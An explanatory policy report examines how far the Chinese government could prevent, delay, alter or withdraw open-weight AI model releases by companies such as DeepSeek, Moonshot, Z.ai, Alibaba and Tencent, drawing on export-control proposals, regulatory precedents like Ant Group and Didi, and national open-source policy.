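# Limits on the Chinese state's practical ability to stop domestic open-weight AI releases

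## Chinese open-weight models and what it would mean to stop a release

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has put on the internet for anyone to download and run. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models this way. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention to the practice in January 2025 with a model called R1. In July 2026, Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. The Chinese government has mostly encouraged this. In October 2026, however, it proposed export controls that could reach the most advanced models, and analysts disagree about how far Beijing could stop a release if it wanted to. They disagree partly because "stop" can mean several things,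 some much harder to do than others.

### Weights, downloads and licences

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to user input. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A company can publish one checkpoint and keep others, including stronger ones, private.

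Anyone who has a model's weights can run it outside the developer's app, adapt it to new purposes and keep their data on their own machines, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Revolut, a British financial company, had 2,000 engineers writing software with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on Revolut's own servers. The developer of a model used this way cannot read the requests, refuse a customer or switch the model off.

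A flagship open-weight model is free to download but needs expensive hardware to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, and even heavy compression only reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 concludes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that a single machine with a consumer graphics card has practically no chance of running it. Those who can run a flagship model themselves are therefore mostly companies, universities, governments and cloud providers. Everyone else uses a smaller model or pays somebody to host the large one.

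Instead of publishing a model's weights, a company can sell access to the model on its own servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The weights never leave the company, which can log requests, block users or change the model at any time. Chinese officials seem to treat this distinction as important. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an explanation from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that the proposed export restrictions would not cover overseas use through APIs, websites and apps, even where the underlying model is subject to control. Beijing wants to more closely oversee transfers of the technology and its deployment on servers abroad.

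"Open source" is a looser term. Many people argue that a model is open source only if the developer also shares the training data and training code, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers do so. Someone with only the weights can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Chinese political language does not distinguish between the two terms. President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that this phrase goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before the present kind of language model existed. It now covers open weights and much else.

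The licence determines what a downloader may lawfully do with a model. A permissive licence allows use, including commercial use, modification and redistribution with minimal conditions. The two common ones are the MIT License and Apache 2.0, which also grants patent rights. Chinese developers moved towards permissive licences during 2025. Alibaba had limited some of its 2024 models to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3, but both released their more capable later models under permissive licences. Some developers tightened their terms again in 2026. Xataka reports that Z.ai dropped the MIT License for GLM-5.3 and now requires a security review of providers with revenue above $10 billion. Moonshot's own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro permits redistribution, but a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first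 sign an agreement with Moonshot.

The right to redistribute matters most for the question of control, because it lets every downloader become a lawful publisher of the same files.

### The main developers, late in 2026

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release capable open models. Six companies matter most here, and their practices at the end of 2026 vary more than their reputation suggests.

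DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and published the weights of its V4 model in April 2026. Moonshot, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging app, published the weights of its flagship Hy4 under Apache 2.0 on 20 November, as TechNode reported in *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

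Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University with state entities among its backers. It released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August but launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November without releasing its weights. The company promises to publish them once it has finished strengthening the model's security, but it has given no date.

Alibaba has alternated between withholding and publishing the weights of its top models. Early in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster attributes this to business reasons, since Alibaba runs a huge cloud service and gains from bringing customers onto it. With Qwen 3.8 it returned to publishing its top models. Then on 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max without weights, and according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, only the smaller Qwen4 models will be open.

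On 22 October, six days after the government proposed its new export controls, a state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, ChinaTechNews reported. Meinhardt and colleagues list MiniMax among the developers of open models.

Use abroad is hard to measure because nobody keeps a central record of who runs a downloaded model. The best current indicator is that Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded open-weight model family in the world in mid-November 2026, according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face, the American site where most open models appear, against 15.8% for American developers.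 In September 2025, 63% of the new derivative models on the site (models made by altering published weights) were built on Chinese models. Download totals include users in China and people who never ran the files, so they are a rough guide to dependence on these models. The figure for derivatives is better evidence of use, because somebody had to do work on each one.

### How a release happens

Before a release, a company builds a model's general ability in pretraining, a long and costly stage, and then refines the model for particular tasks in post-training. It next decides whether to publish, which checkpoint to publish, when, and under what licence. Staff upload the files to a hosting site, usually Hugging Face or ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart that Alibaba runs. Other people then copy the files. Cloud companies put the model on their own servers, hobbyists compress it to fit smaller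 machines, and developers train and upload altered versions.

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting K3, its July model, through a large round of further training across hundreds of fields. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training, opened the model to API customers on 23 October with a promise to release the weights later, and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November.

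That left twelve days in which the public could use the model while the files remained with Moonshot. Tencent's gap was sixteen days. It launched Hy4 on 4 November and announced the same day that weights and system cards (documents on a model's abilities and risks) would follow "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). Z.ai had promised the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after presenting it. An official who wanted to intervene in such a gap would have to deal with one company, whose intentions were already public, rather than with everyone who had downloaded the files after the upload. Companies leave this gap out of habit, but nothing guarantees it. Z.ai published its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on the day of launch.

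### Four meanings of "stopping"

Preventing a release means that the weights never leave the company. Alibaba has so far withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, apparently by its own choice. Foreigners can still buy access to a model whose weights are withheld, and withholding them does nothing about similar models from other developers. Prevention also has to last, because publication can't be undone and a company can reverse a decision to withhold weights at any time, as Alibaba did between Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8.

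A government can delay a release more easily than stop it, and a delay may achieve much of what it wants. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, so that they could fix them before attackers could download the model. But a delay is poor evidence that Beijing intervened. Z.ai planned to launch its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes the delay to American companies getting better at blocking distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and to new US rules that limit Chinese access to computing power in foreign data centres. One source expected the launch to slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

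When a developer alters a model before release, the weights still come out, but with some ability missing or weakened. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced the offensive hacking skills of their autumn models. According to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro solves 81% of the problems on an internal cybersecurity test, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. That cut is modest, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 85.7% in the same results, so customers who find the ability lacking in one Chinese model can get it from another. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training makes misuse harder but that no existing method eliminates the risk. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it further, and may restore some of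 what the developer removed.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company altered a model because officials asked it to. The cuts that Ding and Anderson describe came after the October export proposal, but that timing is equally consistent with government pressure, companies guessing what the final rules will require, or companies worrying about misuse themselves.

Withdrawing a model means deleting its files from the hosting site after release. Transpacifica judges that this would have no practical effect because copies would remain online, though a company might still do it to comply formally.

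Beijing may be able to prevent an open release but unable to withdraw a model once its weights are online, so much depends on whether officials act before the upload.

### Who could act, and why they might

Several bodies have some authority over a release, and none of them has open-weight models as its sole business.

- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls. Reuters reported in July 2026 that it had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.
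- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) writes the list of export-controlled technologies together with MOFCOM.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and the AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, leads security reviews of foreign investment and said in November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.
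- Provincial departments of commerce and of science handle applications to export restricted technology from companies in their area.
- Organisations of the Chinese Communist Party exist inside companies and universities as well as above the ministries, and can convey what the leadership wants without any published rule.

Cyber misuse is the best-documented reason for Chinese authorities to intervene. In October the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, code that uses software flaws to break into systems. Webster thinks officials might act if such abilities endangered important Chinese systems, or if a disaster traced to a Chinese model threatened the country's reputation as the Covid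 pandemic did. He gives similar weight to a demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen. He doubts that officials would act out of fear of dissidents using open models, a motive foreigners often suggest, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware.

Another reason is that publishing a model gives a company's best work to foreign competitors for free. The October draft would allow restrictions on deploying language models overseas if officials deem them "world-leading". Charles Li, an analyst at the security group TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the hacking abilities of these models as strategic assets.

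The evidence for a bargaining motive is weaker. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) presents the draft as China's answer to the controls that the United States has placed on advanced chips since 2022. MOFCOM's spokesman called the measure "necessary" and cited national security, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The two accounts are compatible. A government that licenses exports can grant access to one country and refuse it to another, or trade access for something it wants, such as chips, but it can't do either with weights that anyone can already download.

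## Three views on how far Beijing's control reaches

People who study Chinese AI policy disagree about whether Beijing could keep a model's weights offline. Some think it can whenever it chooses. Others think it has the power but that using it broadly would do Beijing too much harm, so officials will hold back a few models and allow the release of the rest. The most sceptical think the controls would fail in practice. Several commentators combine parts of these views, and much of the disagreement is about whether past crackdowns on Chinese technology companies show how well Beijing could control files that anyone can copy.

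### The case that Beijing can stop a release

Webster makes this case most plainly, writing that the government "certainly has the ability" to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, through the law or otherwise. He concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He had made the same argument in Transpacifica in July, writing that Beijing had "regulatory power at the ready", so the absence of limits suggested a lack of alarm.

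Webster also explains why officials might feel no hurry. The leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, by the usual Silicon Valley estimate. If a new generation of models turns out to be dangerous, the Americans will probably find out first, so Beijing may expect to have time to block the next Chinese release.

This argument is weakest where it infers choice from inaction, because officials who had no way of recognising a dangerous model would also have let all three of those models through. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, relies instead on a government action, the October export proposal. A week after it, she argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could. A draft rule is good evidence that officials want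 that option, but weaker evidence that they could enforce the rule against a company determined to publish.

Better evidence comes from cases in which Chinese authorities acted against large technology companies. Ant Group, the financial technology company that Jack Ma co-founded, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in a $35 billion offering that would probably have been the largest ever. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, as Fortune (2020) reported. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) relied on a rule already in force. It cited the summons and a change in the regulatory environment, and said that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing.

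Didi, a ride-hailing company, got as far as listing in New York at the end of June 2021. The internet regulator, the CAC, opened an investigation the following month, according to China Justice Observer's *China Imposes Administrative Penalty against Didi for Cybersecurity* (2022). A year later the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each, according to the official text in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022). The regulator found 16 violations, including illegal collection of facial recognition data, according to Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022). The company's fine was about 4.5% of its 2021 revenue of 178 billion yuan.

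The Chinese state has delayed releases across the AI industry before. In 2023, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Speaking in July 2026 on ChinaTalk's podcast *China’s Mythos Moment*, Sheehan called these approvals licences in all but name. But the rules covered AI services for the Chinese public, which a company can't run without satisfying the regulator. A company that only wants to put files on an American website doesn't depend on official permission in the same way.

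The small number of leading developers makes the state's job easier. Few companies have the money and computing power to train a flagship model, so the Ministry of Commerce can talk to the leading ones directly, as it did in its meetings on foreign access. Still, the field is wider than those meetings suggest. Lily Ottinger, a staff writer at the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, pointed out in *Kimi and Xi* that even Meituan, a delivery company, has built its own general-purpose model. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, which once kept its models closed, has begun to publish the weights of some flagships.

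Ottinger's colleague Irene Zhang thinks the large number of developers gives Beijing more freedom. The state could take one laboratory's best model for its own use and forbid its release, she argued, because other Chinese laboratories would later reach the same level and could keep competing abroad. Three of her colleagues each put the chance of such a takeover at 15%. If she is right, blocking one model would not keep its abilities out of circulation for long unless officials stopped the next laboratory too.

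### The case that a broad ban would cost too much

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, describes China's support for open weights as a calculated strategy. Openness helps China make up for its shortage of computing power, gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for, and wins users in developing countries. These benefits give the government strong reasons not to ban open models.

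Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights fit Beijing's idea of national security, which includes sovereignty and economic development. They reason that a ministry, bank or army that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system, and may lose access at any time. A closed model from a Chinese supplier fixes the first two problems, but the supplier could still cut the user off. Holding the weights removes that risk and lets the user train the model on classified data.

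This is a good reason to give Chinese institutions the weights but a much weaker reason to give them to everybody, because officials could have a company hand its files to ministries and banks without putting them on Hugging Face. The scheme that Cheung and Wang expect would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. The case for worldwide release must therefore depend mainly on the commercial and diplomatic gains.

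A senior engineer at Z.ai told the two authors that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for China's security, since few outsiders have the hardware to threaten China with them, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. Z.ai benefits from open releases, so the engineer is not a disinterested source. Sheehan, who is more concerned, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that well-funded criminal groups or North Korea could use such models.

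Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, thinks a permanent ban on exporting open models would throw away the greatest international momentum Chinese technology has ever had. She expects a compromise in which customers can use a new model online immediately, but the weights are released only after a security assessment or the grant of a licence. Sheehan also doubts that Beijing will impose wide controls. Since 2023, Beijing has presented China as the country that shares AI while the United States hoards it, and he thinks officials would want any restriction to look like a pause for checks. In his scenario for a model that is very good at hacking, operators of government systems and critical infrastructure would get time to fix their vulnerabilities first, followed by selected companies, and the weights would be released last.

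In August, when Cheung and Wang wrote, legal scholars and official media were still only discussing the idea of separate tiers. The October proposal was closer to law and singled out the most advanced models, so it fits their forecast better than it fits a general ban.

This view is largely compatible with Webster's. He too expects officials to curb open releases only when risks they can't reduce outweigh the benefits, and he notes that they could ask for other measures, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Thorbecke believes Beijing can stop open releases, but Thorbecke's *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* had argued in April that giving up open models might hurt China more than keeping them. These writers largely agree about the state's power and differ in how much they stress the downsides of using it.

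Beijing's restraint may not last. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, argued against Sheehan that commercial and diplomatic interests would start to lose out if outsiders could use Chinese models to hack China. In Sheehan's account, the government cracks down on technology companies when it feels confident and doesn't need them. It gave them more freedom after ChatGPT made China look behind, and DeepSeek's success has since restored some of its confidence. Schaefer suggested that within a year and a half, most customers may keep the same model for years, so a six-month wait for approval would matter much less.

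Controls meant to stop a handful of models may also end up stopping many more. Schaefer expects the Ministry of Commerce to approve releases slowly, because its licensing of rare earths was delayed even when buyer, seller and ministry all wanted a sale to go through. The ministry doesn't know how to judge whether a model is safe, and she thinks no official will want to have approved one that causes a disaster. She saw this happen with data exports, where regulators had to let only safe data out but nobody had told them what counted as safe, so they stopped approving anything. Ottinger similarly worries that a staged release could turn into endless evaluation.

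### The case that control would fail in practice

The full sceptical case is that officials learn of a dangerous model too late, their orders pass through local governments that want the laboratories to succeed, people and companies can leave the country, and nobody can reverse an upload. No single commentator seems to argue all four points, but several argue one or two.

Aqib Zakaria, another ChinaTalk writer, argued in ChinaTalk's July discussion that the government could act too late. He said it doesn't seem to have any system for noticing that a new model can do serious damage, and that "once it's out, it's out". He doubts that regulators test for hacking or biological abilities. If they don't, they could intervene only if the company told them that its next model was different and they believed it. Ottinger's impression from talking to Chinese researchers was that laboratories make their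 models only as safe as the law requires because computing power is short. She thinks the state is in trouble if it relies on laboratories to raise the alarm.

Zakaria and his colleagues present this as a fictional scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, an article with the same title as the podcast. A fictional model called GLM 6 matches Mythos, an American model that Anthropic first restricted to trusted organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Z.ai announces GLM 6 online and publishes the weights a few hours later. Security specialists take a few days to discover what it can do, and then warn officials. The scenario doesn't prove anything about how Beijing would behave, but it identifies a situation in which legal authority is useless because no one recognises the danger until the weights have spread around the world.

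Divided authority adds to the doubt about how far Beijing's control reaches. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), Sacks and Triolo, two specialists on Chinese technology policy, discussed whether the CAC, the planning ministry or some new body is responsible for AI safety, and they left the question open. Schaefer disagrees with people who claim that China controls every aspect of its AI industry. She sees regulators reacting to each new problem as it appears. Sheehan is more impressed with China's system. He says that ministries always compete, but that China has an established channel for reviewing models through the CAC, whereas American officials spent months working out who was in charge.

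The argument from local government is that the provincial officials who process export applications may work for a government that has money or prestige invested in the applicant. The argument from departure is that a founder who expects Beijing to forbid a release could move the company, or a researcher could take the know-how to a new employer. Schaefer believes the authorities began to take this kind of loss seriously when the American company Meta made a deal for Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. She says the deal showed regulators that they needed ways to control technology leaving the country. Both arguments identify ways an order to withhold weights could fail, but neither shows that it would.

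Nobody disputes that an upload is permanent. Cheung and Wang, who expect Beijing to manage releases successfully, add that neither developer nor regulator can see where modified copies have gone. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, raised the same worry in May at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Permanence makes even a single failure to stop an upload very serious, but by itself it doesn't show that officials will fail.

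### How a share listing differs from an upload

Ant could not list in Shanghai without the Shanghai exchange, and the regulators who objected had authority over the exchange. By contrast, a developer can release an open-weight model by uploading the files to Hugging Face, without asking a Chinese institution to process them.

The halt to Ant's listing also showed that a late intervention could roughly restore the earlier situation. Investors had already paid for shares, but according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021), the exchange would help to return their money. Didi had already completed its listing when the CAC began to investigate, but its main business remained in China, so the regulator could spend a year collecting evidence and still impose a penalty. Delay weakens the government's control more after a model's weights are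 uploaded, because people make more copies every hour that no Chinese regulator can reach.

The Ant case is still a fair precedent for the days before an upload, when the founder is in China and the files are on the company's machines. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it launched the model, and regulators needed only a day after summoning Ma to halt Ant's IPO, a far larger transaction. But they would have to decide to act before the upload. The Didi case supports the narrower claim that Beijing can hurt a company that has already done something it dislikes.

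In the Ant case, regulators summoned the company's leaders and the exchange suspended the listing. The exchange then said in a Q&A that Ant and its underwriters had decided on the halt, and that it respected and supported their decision. If a Chinese company says it is voluntarily delaying a model's release, that may be true, or regulators may have summoned its leaders too.

### Deterrence by later punishment

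A government doesn't need to retrieve weights if companies are too afraid to publish them, which is the best reply to the point that releases are permanent. Sheehan said that a Chinese company would have to be "very, very bold and self-destructive" to release a powerful model without warning the CAC, even if it had met every formal requirement. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, said on the same podcast that no Chinese company had ever skipped the advance warning or the registration.

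Schneider responded by citing Didi, which he said had gone ahead with its listing after officials told it not to. Xu replied that a New York listing and a model release were separate matters. If Schneider is right about the warning, Didi shows that a large company with a lot to lose can still misjudge how serious officials are. But Didi did so before anyone had seen the penalty, whereas AI founders have seen it and also remember the crackdown on Ma. Ottinger, who has toured laboratories in China, suggested that researchers there wonder whether a similar crackdown will reach them next.

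A laboratory that publishes one model normally wants to publish another, and it needs staff, computers, customers and investors in China to do so. Irene Zhang reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in 2026 from backers that included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI investment fund. A company in that position would risk far more than a fine of 4.5% of its revenue by defying Beijing. Deterrence is probably the state's strongest form of control over an established laboratory that understands what officials want.

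But fear can't stop a company from publishing a model that it wrongly believes to be harmless, as in the GLM 6 scenario. It is also less likely to deter somebody who has decided to leave China, or an employee who leaks the files in secret. According to press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, officials in meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

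The government's interests also limit deterrence. Ruining a leading laboratory would damage an industry that Beijing wants to succeed, and the founders know it. They can reasonably expect a severe punishment for open defiance and a milder one for an honest mistake. They therefore have good reason to obey clear instructions, but less reason to search hard for dangers that nobody has asked about.

### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

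The most important question is whether officials find out what a model can do before its weights go online. Zakaria thinks the formal tests would miss the abilities that matter. Irene Zhang agrees that the formal tests have this gap, but she doubts that regulators are unaware of those abilities, because the CAC is probably in close contact with the labs. If she is right, Webster has a much stronger case for inferring that Beijing chose not to act from the fact that it hasn't acted.

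ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out that two leading scholars have given nearly opposite accounts of whether a company that files its model with the CAC is notifying the state or asking its permission. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing. They may have been describing different periods, since Sheehan now says that the early approvals worked as licences and have since become more like registration. The CAC once made the whole industry wait for approval and could presumably do so again, but it would have to extend the practice from public services to the publication of model files.

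Beijing's control also depends on who would carry out an order. Sheehan notes that the Ministry of Commerce doesn't test models and has had little to do with AI regulation. The ministry would need another body to judge which models to stop, and provincial officials to process the applications. Past cases can show how those officials behave when a local champion applies, and how easily founders and researchers can leave once Beijing objects.

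The dispute over how much Beijing would lose by delaying releases depends on how users abroad would respond. If they would abandon Chinese models after a wait of a few months, Beijing would lose a lot even under a selective system, and officials would have reason to use it rarely. If most would wait, Beijing could hold back every flagship model for inspection and lose little.

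## National policy in favour of open source

The Chinese government has promoted open source in its AI policy since 2017. A ministry that blocked the release of a strong model's weights would be going against a policy that the country's leaders have publicly endorsed. How much this restrains Beijing depends on exactly what the leaders promised and how much the state would lose if Chinese companies released fewer open models.

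### Open source in official plans

When Beijing issued its 2017 AI plan, open source mostly meant free software tools. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Google and Facebook were giving away their AI programming libraries, and that Chinese companies launched similar projects, such as Baidu's Apollo platform for self-driving cars. Ngor Luong wrote the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

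The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, went further. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *14th Five Year Plan*, the government promises to support open-source communities, improve the law on open-source intellectual property and encourage companies to open up their software code and hardware designs. ChatGPT came out more than a year later, so the drafters are unlikely to have had language model weights in mind.

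National open-source policy first mentioned models explicitly in August 2025, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus". The State Council told provinces and ministries to promote the openness of "models, tools, and datasets" and to encourage universities to give students course credit for open-source work. It also described AI as an "international public good".

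Several ministries followed in January 2026 with a plan for AI in manufacturing, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (CSET translation, 2026), which aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. The Ministry of Commerce, one of the issuing bodies, proposed the October export controls nine months later.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, contains less about open source. The English text hosted by the Austrian Economic Chamber, WKO's *15th Five Year Plan*, has one sentence about strengthening the open-source ecosystem and another about developing "globally open-source technology systems".

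These passages use the verbs "support", "encourage" and "promote", and none of them obliges a company to publish a model or forbids a ministry to stop one. The same documents also commit the government to controls. In AI Plus, the State Council calls for better security assessment and filing of AI systems. The 15th plan adds early warning of risks and "tiered management of technology applications", which is close to the tiered governance that some Chinese legal scholars want for open models. An official could cite the plan to justify blocking a release as easily as a company could cite it to object.

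### Xi's speech and the organisation in Shanghai

Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four points. He called for encouraging open source under the first, on innovation and growth. Under the second, on security, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always remain under human control.

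Specialists on Chinese technology policy paid as much attention to the second point as to the first. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that, as far as is known, Xi had never before spoken of losing control of AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, and that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Schaefer concluded that China wasn't ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Nine days after the speech, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that it expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the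 frontier, because an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads everywhere (CNAS 2026).

Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint China often makes about American export controls. Three months later, China's Ministry of Commerce cited national security to defend its draft, which it published despite the embarrassing contradiction with Xi's position.

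The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The UN secretary-general attended, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up more than a decade ago to lend to developing countries before anyone proposed an alternative. They think access to models now plays the role that loans played then.

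Xi's pledges were more modest than that comparison suggests. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI centres run jointly with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but he did not promise to supply any models. Schaefer thinks the offer is more attractive than most of its kind, but China's earlier organisations for governing technology have had little success, and she wants to see more countries join.

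### What the state gains

China has far less computing power than the United States. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that the country had 5% of the American total, according to a record that Cheung and Wang cite. In Luong's comparison of the largest training runs of 2025, Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 33 times as many calculations as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

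Open weights let one laboratory build on another's pretraining instead of paying for its own. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1's reasoning into a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained. By DeepSeek's account, the result can outperform o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Developers abroad also contribute improvements, and customers who run a model on their own machines don't use the developer's computing capacity. If companies held back only their newest flagships, Chinese laboratories could still share smaller and older models, but they would lose the chance to study each other's best models.

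Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Much AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a rival chip is hard to sell until popular models run well on it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a chipmaker can tune its own software to that model without asking permission. Liang believes Chinese products are quickly reducing CUDA's advantage, although he estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. But a laboratory could share its weights with Huawei privately, as it could with ministries and banks.

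The government also wants AI used throughout the economy. AI Plus targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Open models make that cheaper, because a factory can adapt one without paying a licence fee. Luong describes two feedback loops. In the first, free release leads to wide use, and users make improved versions that attract more users. In the second, factories and robots that run the models generate data that developers can use to build better ones.

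The evidence for the first loop is much stronger than for the second. For the second, Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where AI analysis of camera footage cut repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million yuan a year, but this doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. Luong also reports obstacles. Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered".

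Factories mostly need small models. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a video-captioning model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had adapted from a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many. Officials also have the least reason to stop small models, so Beijing could withhold the largest models and still pursue most of its industrial policy.

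Influence abroad depends more on the big releases. Governments and companies without a leading laboratory have to build on someone else's model, and many choose a Chinese one. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's Rakuten launched in March with some government funding, turned out to be a version of DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly links the nearly one billion downloads of Qwen to China's bid to lead the writing of international rules through WAICO.

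Rakuten can keep using DeepSeek V3 whatever Beijing decides, so China's leverage comes from other countries wanting the next model. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* describes China's offer to developing countries as a promise of absolute control over their own digital infrastructure. A government that accepts the offer may be grateful, but it is less dependent than a customer of a closed service.

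### What the figures in *Two Loops* count

Luong's paper is the source of many of the numbers in this debate. They measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025; American ones from 213 to 622 | Running totals in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group | Counts a minor model the same as a flagship, and leaves out 101 joint US-Chinese models |
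| More than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen | Altered versions on Hugging Face | Includes compressed copies, and misses versions that people keep private |
| Chinese models passed American ones in August 2025 | Total downloads from Hugging Face | One user can download many times |
| Seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese | Hugging Face downloads from 8 November to 8 December 2025 | Covers a single month |
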